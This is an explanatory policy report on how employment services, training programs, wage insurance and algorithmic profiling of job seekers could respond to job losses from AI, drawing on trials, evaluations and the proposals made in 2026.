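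In November 2026 the Swedish data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry into whether the tool is lawful and necessary, how it works, whether it makes automated decisions, and whether job seekers know how the agency uses their data. Linn Sandmark, who heads the unit responsible, said people need to understand this when AI plays a part in decisions that affect their lives so much (Lund, 2026, *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI*). IMY scheduled a full-day inspection for November 24 and has not announced any findings.

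The choice of data can also discourage people from seeking help. In Flanders the service has inferred job seekers' interests and motivation from their activity on its website. The Eticas Foundation cites a trade union leader, Caroline Copers, who objected that people with weak digital skills, who often need the most support, would look unmotivated.

### Scores that select people for checks

Some agencies use similar software to decide whose job search to investigate. A mistaken flag in these compliance checks puts a person who has followed the rules under suspicion and may threaten their income, whereas a mistaken flag in a counseling tool wastes an hour of a caseworker's time.

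France Travail, the French public employment service, scores job seekers for this purpose with an algorithm trained on 60,000 past checks (Leclerc, 2026, *France Travail utilise désormais un algorithme pour noter chaque demandeur d'emploi*). The algorithm could soon cover more than 6 million people a month, because people on minimum-income benefits now register with the service.

The agency is also developing a generative AI tool for its inspectors. *France Travail expérimente une IA générative de contrôle* (2026), by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, published an internal presentation from June. At first, the tool will only summarize the files of people the agency has already selected and list points for attention. It won't start checks or contact anyone. The agency expects the time saved to help the same staff carry out 1.5 million checks in 2027, about 400,000 more than in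 2026. The presentation also mentions making checks systematic by 2030. La Quadrature du Net wants the agency to withdraw the project and warns that the tool could come to question people by email and run checks continuously. That warning goes beyond the first stage but follows from the agency's stated aims.

Suppose 10 percent of job seekers break the job-search rules. Random checks would then investigate nine people who comply for every one who doesn't. If a scoring tool identifies a group in which 25 percent break the rules, checking only that group lowers the ratio to three to one. The best argument for such a tool is that it could spare many people an investigation. But most of the people it flags would still have done nothing wrong, and France Travail plans to increase the number of checks. A model trained on past checks also reproduces inspectors' tendency to penalize some people more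 readily than others.

Checks can also affect the help people receive. If someone tells a caseworker that they have lost confidence and stopped applying, a counselor can use that information to help them, but an inspector can use it against them. Job seekers have a reason to stay quiet if the tools for helping them and the tools for checking on them use the same file.

### What the EU AI Act requires

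The EU's AI Act classes as high-risk any AI that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for essential benefits and services, or to reduce or withdraw them. It doesn't mention risk scores for job seekers by name, but scores that determine access to counseling or select people for checks will probably be covered. The Act also classes as high-risk AI that filters or evaluates job candidates, which could include some matching tools. Suppliers can claim an exemption for software that does only minor preparatory work, but not if it profiles individuals.

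Suppliers of high-risk systems must test them for accuracy and bias and document how they work. A public authority must assess how such a system will affect people's rights before using it. It must also have trained staff oversee the system, keep its logs and tell people when it is used in decisions about them. Those people can ask for an explanation.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them to December 2, 2027. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make the systems they already use comply, unless they significantly change the design. Until then, job seekers must rely mainly on data protection law, as in the Austrian and Swedish cases. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, argue that an employer's software can satisfy privacy rules and still treat workers unfairly. Similarly,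 a risk score can be lawful and still send help to people who won't benefit from it.

### Would a model recognize people displaced by AI?

A model trained before AI reduced hiring would probably rate many displaced office workers as low-risk, because employment history improves predictions more than anything else and theirs is usually excellent. Suppose 25 percent of unemployed bookkeepers used to find work each month. About 3 percent would still be looking after a year (0.75 to the power of 12). If the monthly rate fell to 15 percent, that share would rise to 14 percent, but a model trained on the earlier years would still predict 3 percent. Job finding among exposed workers has so far fallen much less than this, so the error today is probably modest.

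Retraining a model takes time because the service has to wait to see who becomes long-term unemployed. For people who registered during 2026, it can't know until the end of 2027. Fribourg had only five months of new data when it built its models, so it used older records to fill in the longest spells of unemployment. A service that did this now would be assuming that long-term unemployment affects the same kinds of people as before.

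The model may still rank people correctly if hiring slows for everyone. Mueller and Spinnewijn found that differences between job seekers explain little of the rise and fall in job finding over the business cycle, so a recession raises risk broadly and the same people remain most at risk. AI is harder for a model to handle because it may change the ranking, for example by raising the risk for accountants but not for cooks.

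Services could respond by predicting unemployment after six months instead of 12, or by adding current vacancies in each person's occupation. In Flanders, vacancies fell 13 percent overall in a year but 27 percent in financial services (The Brussels Times, *Job offers down by 13% in Flanders*, 2026). A model without that information would overestimate a bank clerk's chances of finding work. In *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs*, Goodger and Wierzbicka (2026) call for live tracking of junior vacancies and of AI use by occupation, which would provide some of the missing data.

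Predictions of how job seekers respond to help would also need updating. Counseling may have worked for bookkeepers because firms were hiring them. A service that relied on that estimate would keep offering interview practice to people who now need to change occupation. New graduates are even harder to assess because they have no employment history.

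## Can training or wage insurance help displaced workers change occupation?

Training can help displaced workers move into a new occupation, but results vary widely between programs. In randomized trials of courses designed around what local employers need, people offered a place earned 14 to 39 percent more in the second year than people who were not. Ordinary public training in the United States has a weaker record. Wage insurance, which pays part of the difference in pay when someone takes a lower-paid job, got workers aged about 50 back to work sooner but did not make them more likely to change industry.

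### What has to change

A laid-off bookkeeper who knows that hospitals and trucking firms are hiring may still lack the skills or license for the work, live too far away, or need more than the jobs pay. Training can supply skills and credentials, a moving allowance can help with distance, and wage insurance can make lower pay easier to accept.

Training also takes time. Suppose the bookkeeper could take a $35,000 job now, or train for a year and then earn $45,000. She would give up $35,000 during the course and then gain $10,000 a year, so she would need three and a half years of work afterward to break even, leaving aside tuition and benefits. The course would be a good investment if she were 35, but a doubtful one if she were 62.

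Many workers in exposed occupations could probably change occupation without much help. In the latest version of *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, 23.9 million of the 34.7 million workers most exposed to AI have an above-average capacity to adjust to losing a job. Another 3.3 million are highly exposed and have little such capacity. In an earlier version, Manning and Aguirre found that such workers mostly have clerical and administrative jobs.

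### Trade Adjustment Assistance

Trade Adjustment Assistance, which ran from 1962 to 2022, was the longest American program for workers hurt by a particular economic shock. Laid-off workers or their representatives petitioned the Department of Labor, and an investigator decided whether foreign competition had caused the layoffs. Workers could qualify if imports had reduced their employer's sales, if their employer had moved production abroad, or if their employer was a supplier or customer of such a firm. Approval covered everyone laid off from the plant during a set period. These workers could get free training and, while they were in training, extended unemployment benefits.

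The program missed most of the people it was meant for. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) reports that officials approved none of the 26 petitions they received in the first six years. Congress loosened the rules in 1974, but the Reagan administration tightened them again, and the approval rate fell from 81 percent in 1980 to below 15 percent in the next two years. Service workers could not qualify until 2009. Competition from China may have eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s, yet from 2004 to 2006 the program covered only about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training. The program stopped accepting new workers in 2022, when Congress failed to renew it.

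Even workers who qualified often waited months or years for help. In the 1980s, states had to apply for administrative funding every year, so they could not build a permanent staff of counselors.

The workers who did get help seem to have gained from it. Petitions were assigned to investigators almost at random, and some investigators approved far more petitions than others from the same industry. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman 2018) used these differences to estimate the effect of the benefits, much as an encouragement design uses a random invitation. It followed about 300,000 displaced workers through Census Bureau records. Workers who took up the benefits gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they trained, but ten years later they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who had not retrained. About a third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest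 from working more.

The program also helped people switch industries. In counties with above-average unemployment, it made workers about 28 percentage points more likely to switch industries and about 20 points more likely to move to another local labor market. Online advice and job search counseling have not produced changes on this scale.

The yearly gains shrank, and by the tenth year the two groups earned the same. The gains faded only in states where training was short, and most courses were vocational programs shorter than a typical college degree. Hyman attributes this to the courses teaching skills that employers wanted at the time but that soon went out of date. If so, short courses in today's AI tools could lose their value even faster.

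Training cost about $10,000 a year and the extended unemployment benefits about $15,000 a year, usually for two years, so the total cost was about the same as the worker's gain. Hyman estimated an annual rate of return between 0 and 9.1 percent and considers that a lower bound, partly because some approved workers never used the benefits.

A 2012 evaluation for the Department of Labor by the research firm Mathematica was far more negative, estimating a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant. It followed workers for only four years, so it counted all of their lost earnings during training but only some of the later gains. Many participants also finished training during the Great Recession. The evaluation compared them with similar unemployed people who had not joined, who may have differed in ways the data did not show, a problem that Hyman's method handles better.

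A similar program for AI would have to decide which layoffs AI had caused. Trade investigators struggled to separate the effects of imports from those of new technology, and employers' stated reasons for cutting jobs are unreliable. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth argues that most help should go to displaced workers whatever caused their job loss, with quick approval and little paperwork.

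### Courses designed around employers

The provider of a sectoral training program, usually a community organization, first picks an industry that is hiring locally and asks employers what skills they need. It then selects applicants, trains them, helps them find jobs and stays in touch with them and their employers afterward. It therefore acts as both a school and a labor market intermediary.

*Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviews four randomized evaluations covering eight programs and 6,465 people, most of whom had low incomes and no college degree. The table shows how much more people earned if they were randomly assigned a place.

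| Evaluation | Industries | Gain in second year | Later gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkAdvance, four providers | IT, health care, manufacturing, transportation, environmental cleanup | 14% | 11% after five to six years |
| Sectoral Employment Impact Study, three providers | IT, health care, manufacturing, construction | 29% | Not measured |
| Year Up, ages 18 to 24 | IT, business and finance | 39% | 34% in fifth year |

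The fourth program, Project Quest in San Antonio, supports people through one to three years of health care courses at community colleges. It was still raising earnings 11 years after the lottery, while gains from older training programs usually faded.

Per Scholas, an IT training provider in New York, took part in two of the evaluations. It raised second-year earnings by 35 percent for people who entered around 2004 and by 26 percent for those who entered around 2012, so its success was probably not luck. But a WorkAdvance provider that trained people for environmental cleanup jobs had little effect on their earnings.

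Providers screened applicants before the lottery. The WorkAdvance providers required reading and math skills at a sixth-grade to high school level, and some required a drug test. Applicants had to attend interviews and other sessions, which probably discouraged the less motivated. Because the screening came first, it can't explain why lottery winners earned more than losers. But the results apply only to people who would pass the screening, and a public service that has to take everyone should expect smaller gains.

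Screening may also have helped graduates get hired, if employers trusted the provider's judgment. Katz and colleagues think the training itself mattered too. Two of the WorkAdvance providers initially focused on placing people in jobs quickly, then shifted toward training them first. The results from the two periods suggest that screening and placement alone would not have produced the gains. After two years, the trained group was also more than twice as likely as the comparison group to be working in the chosen industry, and the gains came mainly from better-paid jobs rather than more employment. Firms have little reason to pay for such training, because a rival can hire the worker afterward.

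The trials don't measure crowding out. It should be smaller in an industry that is short of workers, so the provider's choice of industry matters a great deal. Several of these programs trained people for IT jobs, which were a good choice in 2012. AI can now do much of the work in many IT occupations, so a provider would have to check whether employers still plan to hire beginners.

An accountant with a degree differs in many ways from the people in these trials. She would easily pass the screening, but a course that leads to an entry-level job might leave her earning much less than before.

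### Ordinary public training

Most federally funded employment help in the United States now comes under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) of 2014. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) examined about 23 million completed periods of participation. Only about 5 percent included formal training, and most of the others involved lighter help such as job matching and career counseling. Where the records were good enough to tell, 27 percent of participants returned to the same occupation and 45 percent to the same industry.

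People who got training were more likely to change occupation. Before training, they most often worked in customer service or as supermarket or store cashiers. Afterward, 16 percent drove trucks and 13 percent were nurses or medical assistants. Truck drivers and nurses need licenses, and a training program, unlike a job board, can help people get them.

It is less clear that the training raised their pay. Over three-quarters of trainees earned more afterward, but they had earned only about half as much as other participants beforehand. People often sign up for training after a few unusually bad months, and their earnings would have partly recovered anyway. Jacobs and Canedy also cite older randomized trials of public programs that found no significant improvement in employment or earnings. The international evaluations that Card and colleagues pooled were more positive, so the weak American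 results may have more to do with how the United States runs and funds its programs than with training in general.

Better advice on which course to take could help. Jacobs and Canedy cite a 2023 paper by the economist David Deming, which reports that people with training vouchers choose among more than 75,000 programs without comparable figures on how well each one works. About 200,000 people a year receive vouchers, at a total cost of about $500 million, or $2,500 each. Around 40 percent of participants end up in low-paid support jobs such as nursing assistant. An adviser who knew which local courses led to good jobs could steer people toward them, but someone would first have to collect that information.

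Closer links with employers also seem to help. Jacobs and Canedy scored participants on changes in pay and in how routine their work was. About 71 percent of people in registered apprenticeships or courses customized for an employer improved, compared with 58 percent of those who received no training. This is weaker evidence than the sectoral trials because apprentices choose to apply, employers choose whom to take, and very few records had enough information to calculate a score.

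### Retraining people from AI-exposed jobs

*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) uses WIOA records to study people who had left occupations that AI could affect. It matches about 108,000 trainees from 2012 to 2023 with similar people who received only job search help. The two people in each pair had left the same broad type of occupation, with similar AI exposure, and had finished their programs in the same year.

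Over the next nine months, trainees from highly exposed occupations earned about $1,470 more per quarter, or about 14 percent more, than the workers they were matched with. Their gain was about 25 percent smaller than that of trainees from less exposed occupations. Trainees who aimed for another highly exposed occupation gained only about $1,040 a quarter. This group includes both people who trained for ordinary office jobs and people who learned to work with AI.

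Hyman and colleagues later extended the data to 2024. The gain for trainees from highly exposed occupations rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024, mainly because trainees moved into less exposed occupations. In the first version, the researchers also found that returns were highest when employers were short of workers, and suggested that a certificate counts for more when firms are less selective. Employers are hiring less freely now, so gains as large as $3,000 may not last.

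Several features of the study could make training look better than it is:

- Caseworkers decide who may train. If they favor motivated people, those people might have earned more without training. The trainees and their matches had similar earnings beforehand, which is reassuring but doesn't rule this out.
- Only 22 percent of training records included the occupation codes the study needed.
- The main results cover only people who had earnings in all three quarters before the program and all three afterward, so they leave out trainees who found no work. Hyman and colleagues report that including people with gaps in their earnings made almost no difference.
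- Nine months is too short to show whether the gains fade, as they did under Trade Adjustment Assistance.

Jacobs and Canedy also found a different trend in the same program. The share of participants whose score improved fell from 65 percent in 2020 to 48 percent in 2023, while the estimated return to training was rising. Both findings could be right, because most participants had no training, and the advantage of those who did would grow if the untrained participants fared worse.

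The most common occupations among the study's exposed workers were customer service representative, cashier and office clerk, one of its economists told the Harvard Gazette (2025). These workers are not typical of the professionals who worry about AI, so the results are most useful for clerical workers, the group that Manning and Aguirre consider most vulnerable.

### Wage insurance

Training suits people who have the time and money to wait for a better job, while wage insurance is for people who go back to work sooner at lower pay. The American version, part of Trade Adjustment Assistance, was for workers aged 50 or over whose new jobs paid no more than $50,000 a year. It paid half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000 in total.

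The table shows what a worker who used to earn $50,000 would receive.

| New salary | Supplement in first year | Supplement in second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $45,000 | $2,500 | $2,500 | $5,000 |
| $40,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| $30,000 | $10,000 | None, because of the cap | $10,000 |

With the wage insurance supplement, a $40,000 job pays as much as a $45,000 one, so the worker has more reason to search harder for such a job and accept it. But people may settle for a bad job and be stuck with low pay when the supplement ends.

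*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compares workers who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50, the age cutoff for wage insurance. Disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, so the study subtracts the difference at that age among workers whose petitions were denied. It covers 76,500 workers.

Workers eligible for wage insurance were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to be employed during the first two years. The difference disappeared by the end of the fourth year, but by then they had earned about $18,000 more, not counting the supplement. That was about 26 percent more than the $68,630 earned by workers just too young to qualify. Most of the gain came from returning to work about three months sooner. Hyman, Kovak and Leive found no sign that the new jobs were worse or paid less. The Swiss benefit cuts also sped up the return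 to work, but they lowered pay.

Supporters hoped the supplement would help people move into growing industries, but eligible workers were no more likely to change industry or move to another area. Most displaced workers in the study changed industry anyway. The workers studied were about 50, and younger workers, who have more time to build a new career, might respond differently.

The comparison may make wage insurance look better than it is, because younger workers could keep their extended benefits only if they trained, which delayed their return to work. Simulations in the study suggest that this was not the main reason for the difference. Hyman, Kovak and colleagues (2021), in *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories*, found that in Virginia, wage insurance and training under the program might have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings.

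The scheme more than paid for itself because the government saved on unemployment benefits and collected more tax. That calculation assumes the workers the scheme helped took no jobs from others, which is reasonable when it covered less than 0.3 percent of new benefit claimants. A national program might crowd out more people.

The supplement replaces only a small part of a lasting loss. The worker in the earlier example, whose new job paid $5,200 a year less, would receive $2,600 a year for two years. That is a tenth of the $52,000 she would lose over ten years.

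An intermediary has less to do in wage insurance than in training, but it can still determine whether the scheme works. Someone has to tell workers about the supplement before they turn down a job it would have made worthwhile. In Germany, a similar scheme attracted few people even after researchers sent out information about it, perhaps because workers had to apply before starting the new job. Other studies there found that placement agencies took little interest in programs for older workers. A Canadian trial paid 75 percent of the difference between workers' old and new wages but had modest effects, partly because many people couldn't find full-time work within the required 26 weeks.

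Wage insurance could also make it easier for an adviser to suggest a new occupation, since the supplement would cover part of the pay cut while the worker gained experience. But the American rules would exclude many of the people AI may displace. A 40-year-old bookkeeper would be too young, and a software developer whose pay fell from $120,000 to $70,000 would still earn too much to qualify.

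## How large a job shock could intermediaries absorb?

Good counseling could probably offset a rise in unemployment as small as the one economists have linked to AI so far, if it reached most unemployed people and those it helped took few jobs that others would have gotten. It could not offset a one-third rise in the separation rate. Most European employment services are losing staff, and the main policy proposals of 2026 treat better matching as a minor part of the response to AI job losses.

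### A stress test

The formula u = s / (s + f) shows how much faster people would have to find work after a shock. The table starts from the earlier example, in which 1.5 percent of workers become unemployed and 30 percent of unemployed people find work each month, so unemployment settles at 4.8 percent. It then shows what happens if intermediaries raise the job-finding rate by 1 percent, about as much as the French emails on hiring firms did, or by 15 percent, the top of the range for the German offices with smaller caseloads.

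| Shock | Unemployment with no response | With 1% faster job finding | With 15% faster job finding | Speed-up needed to return to 4.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job finding falls to 28.7% | 5.0% | 4.9% | 4.3% | 4% |
| Job finding falls to 25% | 5.7% | 5.6% | 5.0% | 20% |
| Separations rise to 2% | 6.3% | 6.2% | 5.5% | 33% |
| Separations rise to 2% and job finding falls to 25% | 7.4% | 7.3% | 6.5% | 60% |
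| Separations rise to 2% and job finding falls to 18% | 10.0% | 9.9% | 8.8% | 122% |

The smallest shock adds 0.2 percentage points to unemployment, which is how much Ahn and Carollo think the natural rate has risen since late 2022. Some counseling programs have had effects large enough to offset that increase. Recommendations would offset about a quarter of it.

If the separation rate rises from 1.5 to 2 percent, the job-finding rate has to rise by a third, from 30 to 40 percent, to keep unemployment at 4.8 percent. Even the German result would offset only about half of the increase in unemployment. But this would be a very large shock, with about 476,000 more people becoming unemployed every month in a labor force of 100 million. The American labor force is larger than that, and employers there have blamed AI for only about 13,000 announced job cuts a month this year.

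Few trials measure the job-finding rate, so their results can't be used directly in the formula. The Dutch message about other occupations raised employment after 18 months by 5.2 percent. If 10 percent of the trial's participants who were still unemployed would have found work each month without the message, and nobody lost a job again, about 85 percent would have been working after 18 months. Raising that share by 5.2 percent would take a 17 percent rise in the monthly rate. A modest gain in employment can therefore reflect a large rise in the job-finding rate, at least among people who search for a long time.

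Crowding out can make intermediaries' effect much smaller, so the formula should use the effect that remains after subtracting it. In the Swedish trial of extra meetings, the gap between participants and other job seekers at the same offices is equivalent to an 11 percent rise in the monthly rate of leaving unemployment. After subtracting the losses of people who got no extra meetings, the rise is only about 0.8 percent.

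The effect of intermediaries also depends on how many unemployed people they reach. A 15 percent gain in the job-finding rate for a quarter of the unemployed raises the overall rate by less than 4 percent. Low coverage is a realistic worry in the United States, where the reemployment interviews cover only people who claim unemployment benefits. According to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, almost 75 percent of unemployed people who might have been eligible for benefits in 2022 did not apply.

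### What the formula leaves out

The unemployment rate can fall because people stop looking for work. After the rise in separations to 2 percent, 6.25 million people in a labor force of 100 million would be unemployed. If 1 million of them stopped looking, the unemployment rate would fall from 6.25 to 5.3 percent with no increase in employment. That is a larger drop than the German counseling result would produce.

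The formula also ignores pay. A bookkeeper who earned $50,000 and now earns $30,000 in a shop counts as a complete success.

Third, the formula treats the separation rate and the job-finding rate as unrelated. When more people lose their jobs, more of them compete for each vacancy, and the job-finding rate falls. If there are no new vacancies, the range of estimates from Petrongolo and Pissarides implies that a rise in separations to 2 percent would push unemployment to between 7 and 8 percent, not the 6.3 percent the formula gives.

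Firms may respond by opening more jobs, because hiring has become easier. But creating enough jobs would be as hard as matching people to them. Without better matching, firms would have to advertise at least 78 percent more vacancies to hold unemployment at 4.8 percent. For comparison, the US openings rate at its peak in March 2022 was 63 percent higher than it was this October.

### Staff and money

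If separations rose, unemployment would move most of the way to its new level within about six months, so a service would have to expand quickly. Equitable Growth (2026) similarly concludes from the history of trade adjustment that help should match the size of the disruption and arrive fast.

Few public employment services look ready to do that. *The World of Public Employment Services 2026* surveyed 78 of them in 75 countries. WAPES, their world association, helped produce the survey and reports in *Public Employment Services urged to boost response to labour market shocks* (2026) that only 38 percent of the countries provide the full set of services, which includes both income support and labor market programs.

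*Trends in PES* (Jalvingh, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed data on 32 European services, most of which have cut staff. Twenty-four named limited resources as a current challenge, and 23 named larger caseloads. Adjusted for inflation, spending in 2024 was 25 percent below its 2010 level. Part of that decline is harmless, because registered unemployment also fell and more than half of the money goes on benefits. But in 2024, spending rose by 8 percent on average at services that pay benefits and fell by 5 percent at those that don't. When unemployment rises, funding for benefits increases automatically, but more money for caseworkers usually requires a political decision.

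Counselors' caseloads vary widely between countries. Under the EU's Youth Guarantee, which promises people under 30 a job, training or education within four months, one counselor looks after 39 young people in Slovakia, 70 in Bulgaria, 174 in Czechia and 220 in Luxembourg. These young people are the clients most like the graduates whom firms have stopped hiring.

Suppose an office has 1,000 clients and ten caseworkers, about the German ratio outside the pilot. If separations rose to 2 percent, it would have about 1,300 clients and would need 33 caseworkers to bring caseloads down to the pilot's level of 40. The German agency staffed its pilot quickly with newcomers, but only at 14 offices.

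Reorganizing employment services during a shock is also risky. Finland moved its services from the central government to municipalities in January 2025, when jobs were already hard to find. The OECD reports that some municipalities could not deliver the full service in the first year and that offices were short of staff and money. It warns that a major reform can disrupt services for several years before the benefits appear.

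In fiscal year 2024, the US Congress provided roughly $380 million for the reemployment interviews and about $675 million for the state employment offices that serve all job seekers. Rhode Island's program cost about $256 for each person it selected. At that price, $380 million would pay for about 1.5 million people a year. Employers displaced about 2.5 million workers a year between 2023 and 2025, so the money would not cover one round of interviews for every displaced worker, even in ordinary times.

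### Could AI free caseworkers' time?

AI could do some of the paperwork that takes up caseworkers' time. In Bulgaria, administrative duties leave staff less time for job seekers, according to the OECD's *Unlocking staff potential at the NEA through strategic resource use*. Jalvingh and colleagues found that European employment services have mostly digitized routine steps such as registration and vacancy matching. Career guidance still tends to happen in person. Worldwide, only 4 percent of employment services use tools such as chatbots, according to WAPES. Most European services use AI, but that count includes older profiling software.

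Measured savings are rare. Kela, Finland's social insurance institution, uses AI to sort the documents attached to benefit applications, and estimates suggest this saves the work of 38 full-time caseworkers. But Kela processes benefits and doesn't counsel job seekers, and the estimates don't show that anyone found work sooner.

Even with a generous estimate of the time AI saves, caseloads would remain far above the German pilot's. If a caseworker with 100 clients spends 30 percent of the week on paperwork and AI halves that time, the time left for clients rises from 70 to 85 percent of the week. Each client then gets as much time as they would in a caseload of 82 without AI.

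Managers may also spend the saved time on something other than counseling, as France Travail plans to do with its extra checks on job seekers. Whether AI improves counseling depends partly on how managers use that time.

### Intermediaries face the same shock

Intermediaries employ the kind of office workers that AI may displace, and many of the jobs they fill are office jobs. The staffing industry describes its role in solving labor market problems as central in the World Employment Confederation's *Industry Impact Report 2026* (2026). But agencies earn money from hours worked, so their income falls when clients stop hiring, which is when the most people need placing. This decline has already begun in American office staffing. AI can do some of a recruiter's work, as the Philippine interview experiment showed, but that doesn't help an agency whose clients have no openings.

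Public services don't depend on fees, but they do depend on employers telling them about jobs. Monthly vacancies reported to European services fell by 11 percent in 2024, and the share of all vacancies reported to them has been shrinking for years.

Intermediaries' core work is also partly automatable. *The future of public employment services in the age of artificial intelligence* (Huort, 2026), a WAPES white paper, lists reading CVs, spotting transferable skills and suggesting career paths as tasks that software can now help with or do. Huort fears that a few technology companies will take over job placement and career guidance because they control the AI. OpenAI's plan for a jobs platform makes this worry more than theoretical, although the platform has not launched yet.

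It may not matter to a displaced worker who runs the matching software if it works. But a private platform might concentrate on people who are easy to place and leave the rest to a public service that employers had stopped using.

### The proposals of 2026

Most of the year's proposals put income support before matching. Anthropic (2026), which makes the AI model Claude, published a framework in June with three tiers based on the US unemployment rate.

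| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Savings accounts with a stake in AI growth, wage insurance, easier licensing, tax credits for keeping workers, training grants, better job-matching systems |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits with automatic triggers, retraining and relocation help for the worst-hit industries, payments to people whose benefits have run out and to new entrants who can't find work |
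| Above past peaks | Long-term income support, new taxes, possibly a universal basic income |

Anthropic cites the recommender trials and calls their effects on reemployment modest. It prioritizes income support because it considers that the more tractable problem. As unemployment rises, its proposals shift from helping people change jobs to replacing their income. Anthropic sells the technology that may cause the disruption, so it has an interest in solutions that leave AI on the market. But it says it would support rules to slow displacement if the economy could not keep up.

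OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* proposes cash, training and wage insurance that expand automatically when disruption from AI passes a set threshold. The company's June agenda adds regional hubs that would connect employers, unions, colleges and local workforce boards. In Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), a critic who worked in the US Senate said that the ideas are not wrong, but that OpenAI names solutions without building the means to deliver them.

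If support depended on disruption from AI, proving what caused each layoff would be difficult, as it was under trade adjustment. Anthropic avoids that problem by basing the threshold on the overall unemployment rate, but the national rate can stay low while one occupation collapses, and it falls when people stop looking for work. Anthropic therefore suggests also watching labor force participation, underemployment and wages.

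*AI Disruption Plan* (Horwitz and Moller, 2026), from the center-left think tank Third Way, gives intermediaries a larger role. It would turn American Job Centers, the local offices that help job seekers, into workforce hubs with current vacancy data, links to employers and strong rewards for performance. The plan also includes a national minimum for unemployment benefits, wage insurance for older workers and many more apprenticeships. Taxing investment income more like wages would fund it, raising an estimated $40 billion a year, about 100 times what Congress gave the reemployment interviews.

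Rewarding quick placements could lead to poor matches. The OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* proposes instead judging the programs the foundation funds by whether people end up with better and more stable work.

Equitable Growth focuses on the weakness of existing programs. Unemployment insurance replaces less than 15 percent of the average weekly wage in some states, including Florida and Arizona. Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina pay it for at most 12 weeks, while most states pay for up to 26. Small, short-lived payments push people to take the first job they find, which limits how much an adviser can help. Equitable Growth suggests restoring the closer link that unemployment insurance once had with the Employment Service, the federal program that matches and counsels job seekers. It argues that even a repaired system would fall short if AI caused widespread job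 losses. Its *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* adds that uncertainty about the pace and scale of those losses is not a reason to wait.

Others object to creating programs specifically for AI. Will Raderman of the Searchlight Institute and Alex Mechanick of the Niskanen Center want Congress to expand existing unemployment and reemployment programs for all workers, not only those who can prove that AI took their jobs, according to Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'*. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* makes the same case and rejects a version of Trade Adjustment Assistance for programmers. This position seems stronger, since most of the recent decline in job finding has been outside the occupations most exposed to AI.

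### Would a shock overwhelm them?

People who disagree about whether intermediaries could absorb job losses from AI mostly disagree about how large those losses will be. In *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*, Sperling contrasts the head of the International Monetary Fund, who has warned of a "tsunami", with forecasters at Goldman Sachs and McKinsey who expect AI to add jobs overall.

Several groups think mass unemployment is unlikely. The Economic Policy Institute's *In the age of AI, new report explains how policymakers can empower* finds no compelling evidence that AI affects labor markets more powerfully than earlier technologies did. The institute, which is close to the labor movement, favors restoring workers' bargaining power, strengthening social insurance and keeping the economy at full employment. On the other side politically, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026)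 argues that practical reforms could prevent social upheaval and that OpenAI's ideas would entangle business with government. Horwitz and Moller also expect disruption but not permanent job loss.

If they are right, intermediaries have a manageable task, and full employment would help intermediaries more than any software would. Counseling displaced fewer other job seekers where jobs were easier to find.

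Huort draws the opposite conclusion from the history of earlier technologies. Mines and steelworks closed over decades and in particular regions, so employment services could absorb the shock by retraining people after the closures. He thinks AI will spread across every sector within years, perhaps months, and that services should become "architects" of the change by identifying exposed occupations early, retraining people before they lose their jobs, steering training budgets and helping to regulate AI. He doesn't estimate what this would cost. The argument for acting early is sensible, but a service that can't see its current clients often enough is badly placed to take on employed people as well.

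Anthropic warns of a worse case, in which AI could replace human labor in most of the economy, and retraining, job matching and help with moving might fail to restore full employment. There would then be too few vacancies to match people to, and the useful question would be how to slow the losses.

By the formula, if separations were going to rise to 2 percent a month, preventing half of the increase would lower unemployment about as much as a 15 percent rise in job finding. Anthropic has proposed tax credits for firms that move workers into new roles, which could prevent some separations, though it concedes that such schemes can prop up unproductive firms and attract fraud. The credits would also do little about the damage seen so far, which comes mainly from slower hiring, because firms couldn't claim them for graduates they never hired.
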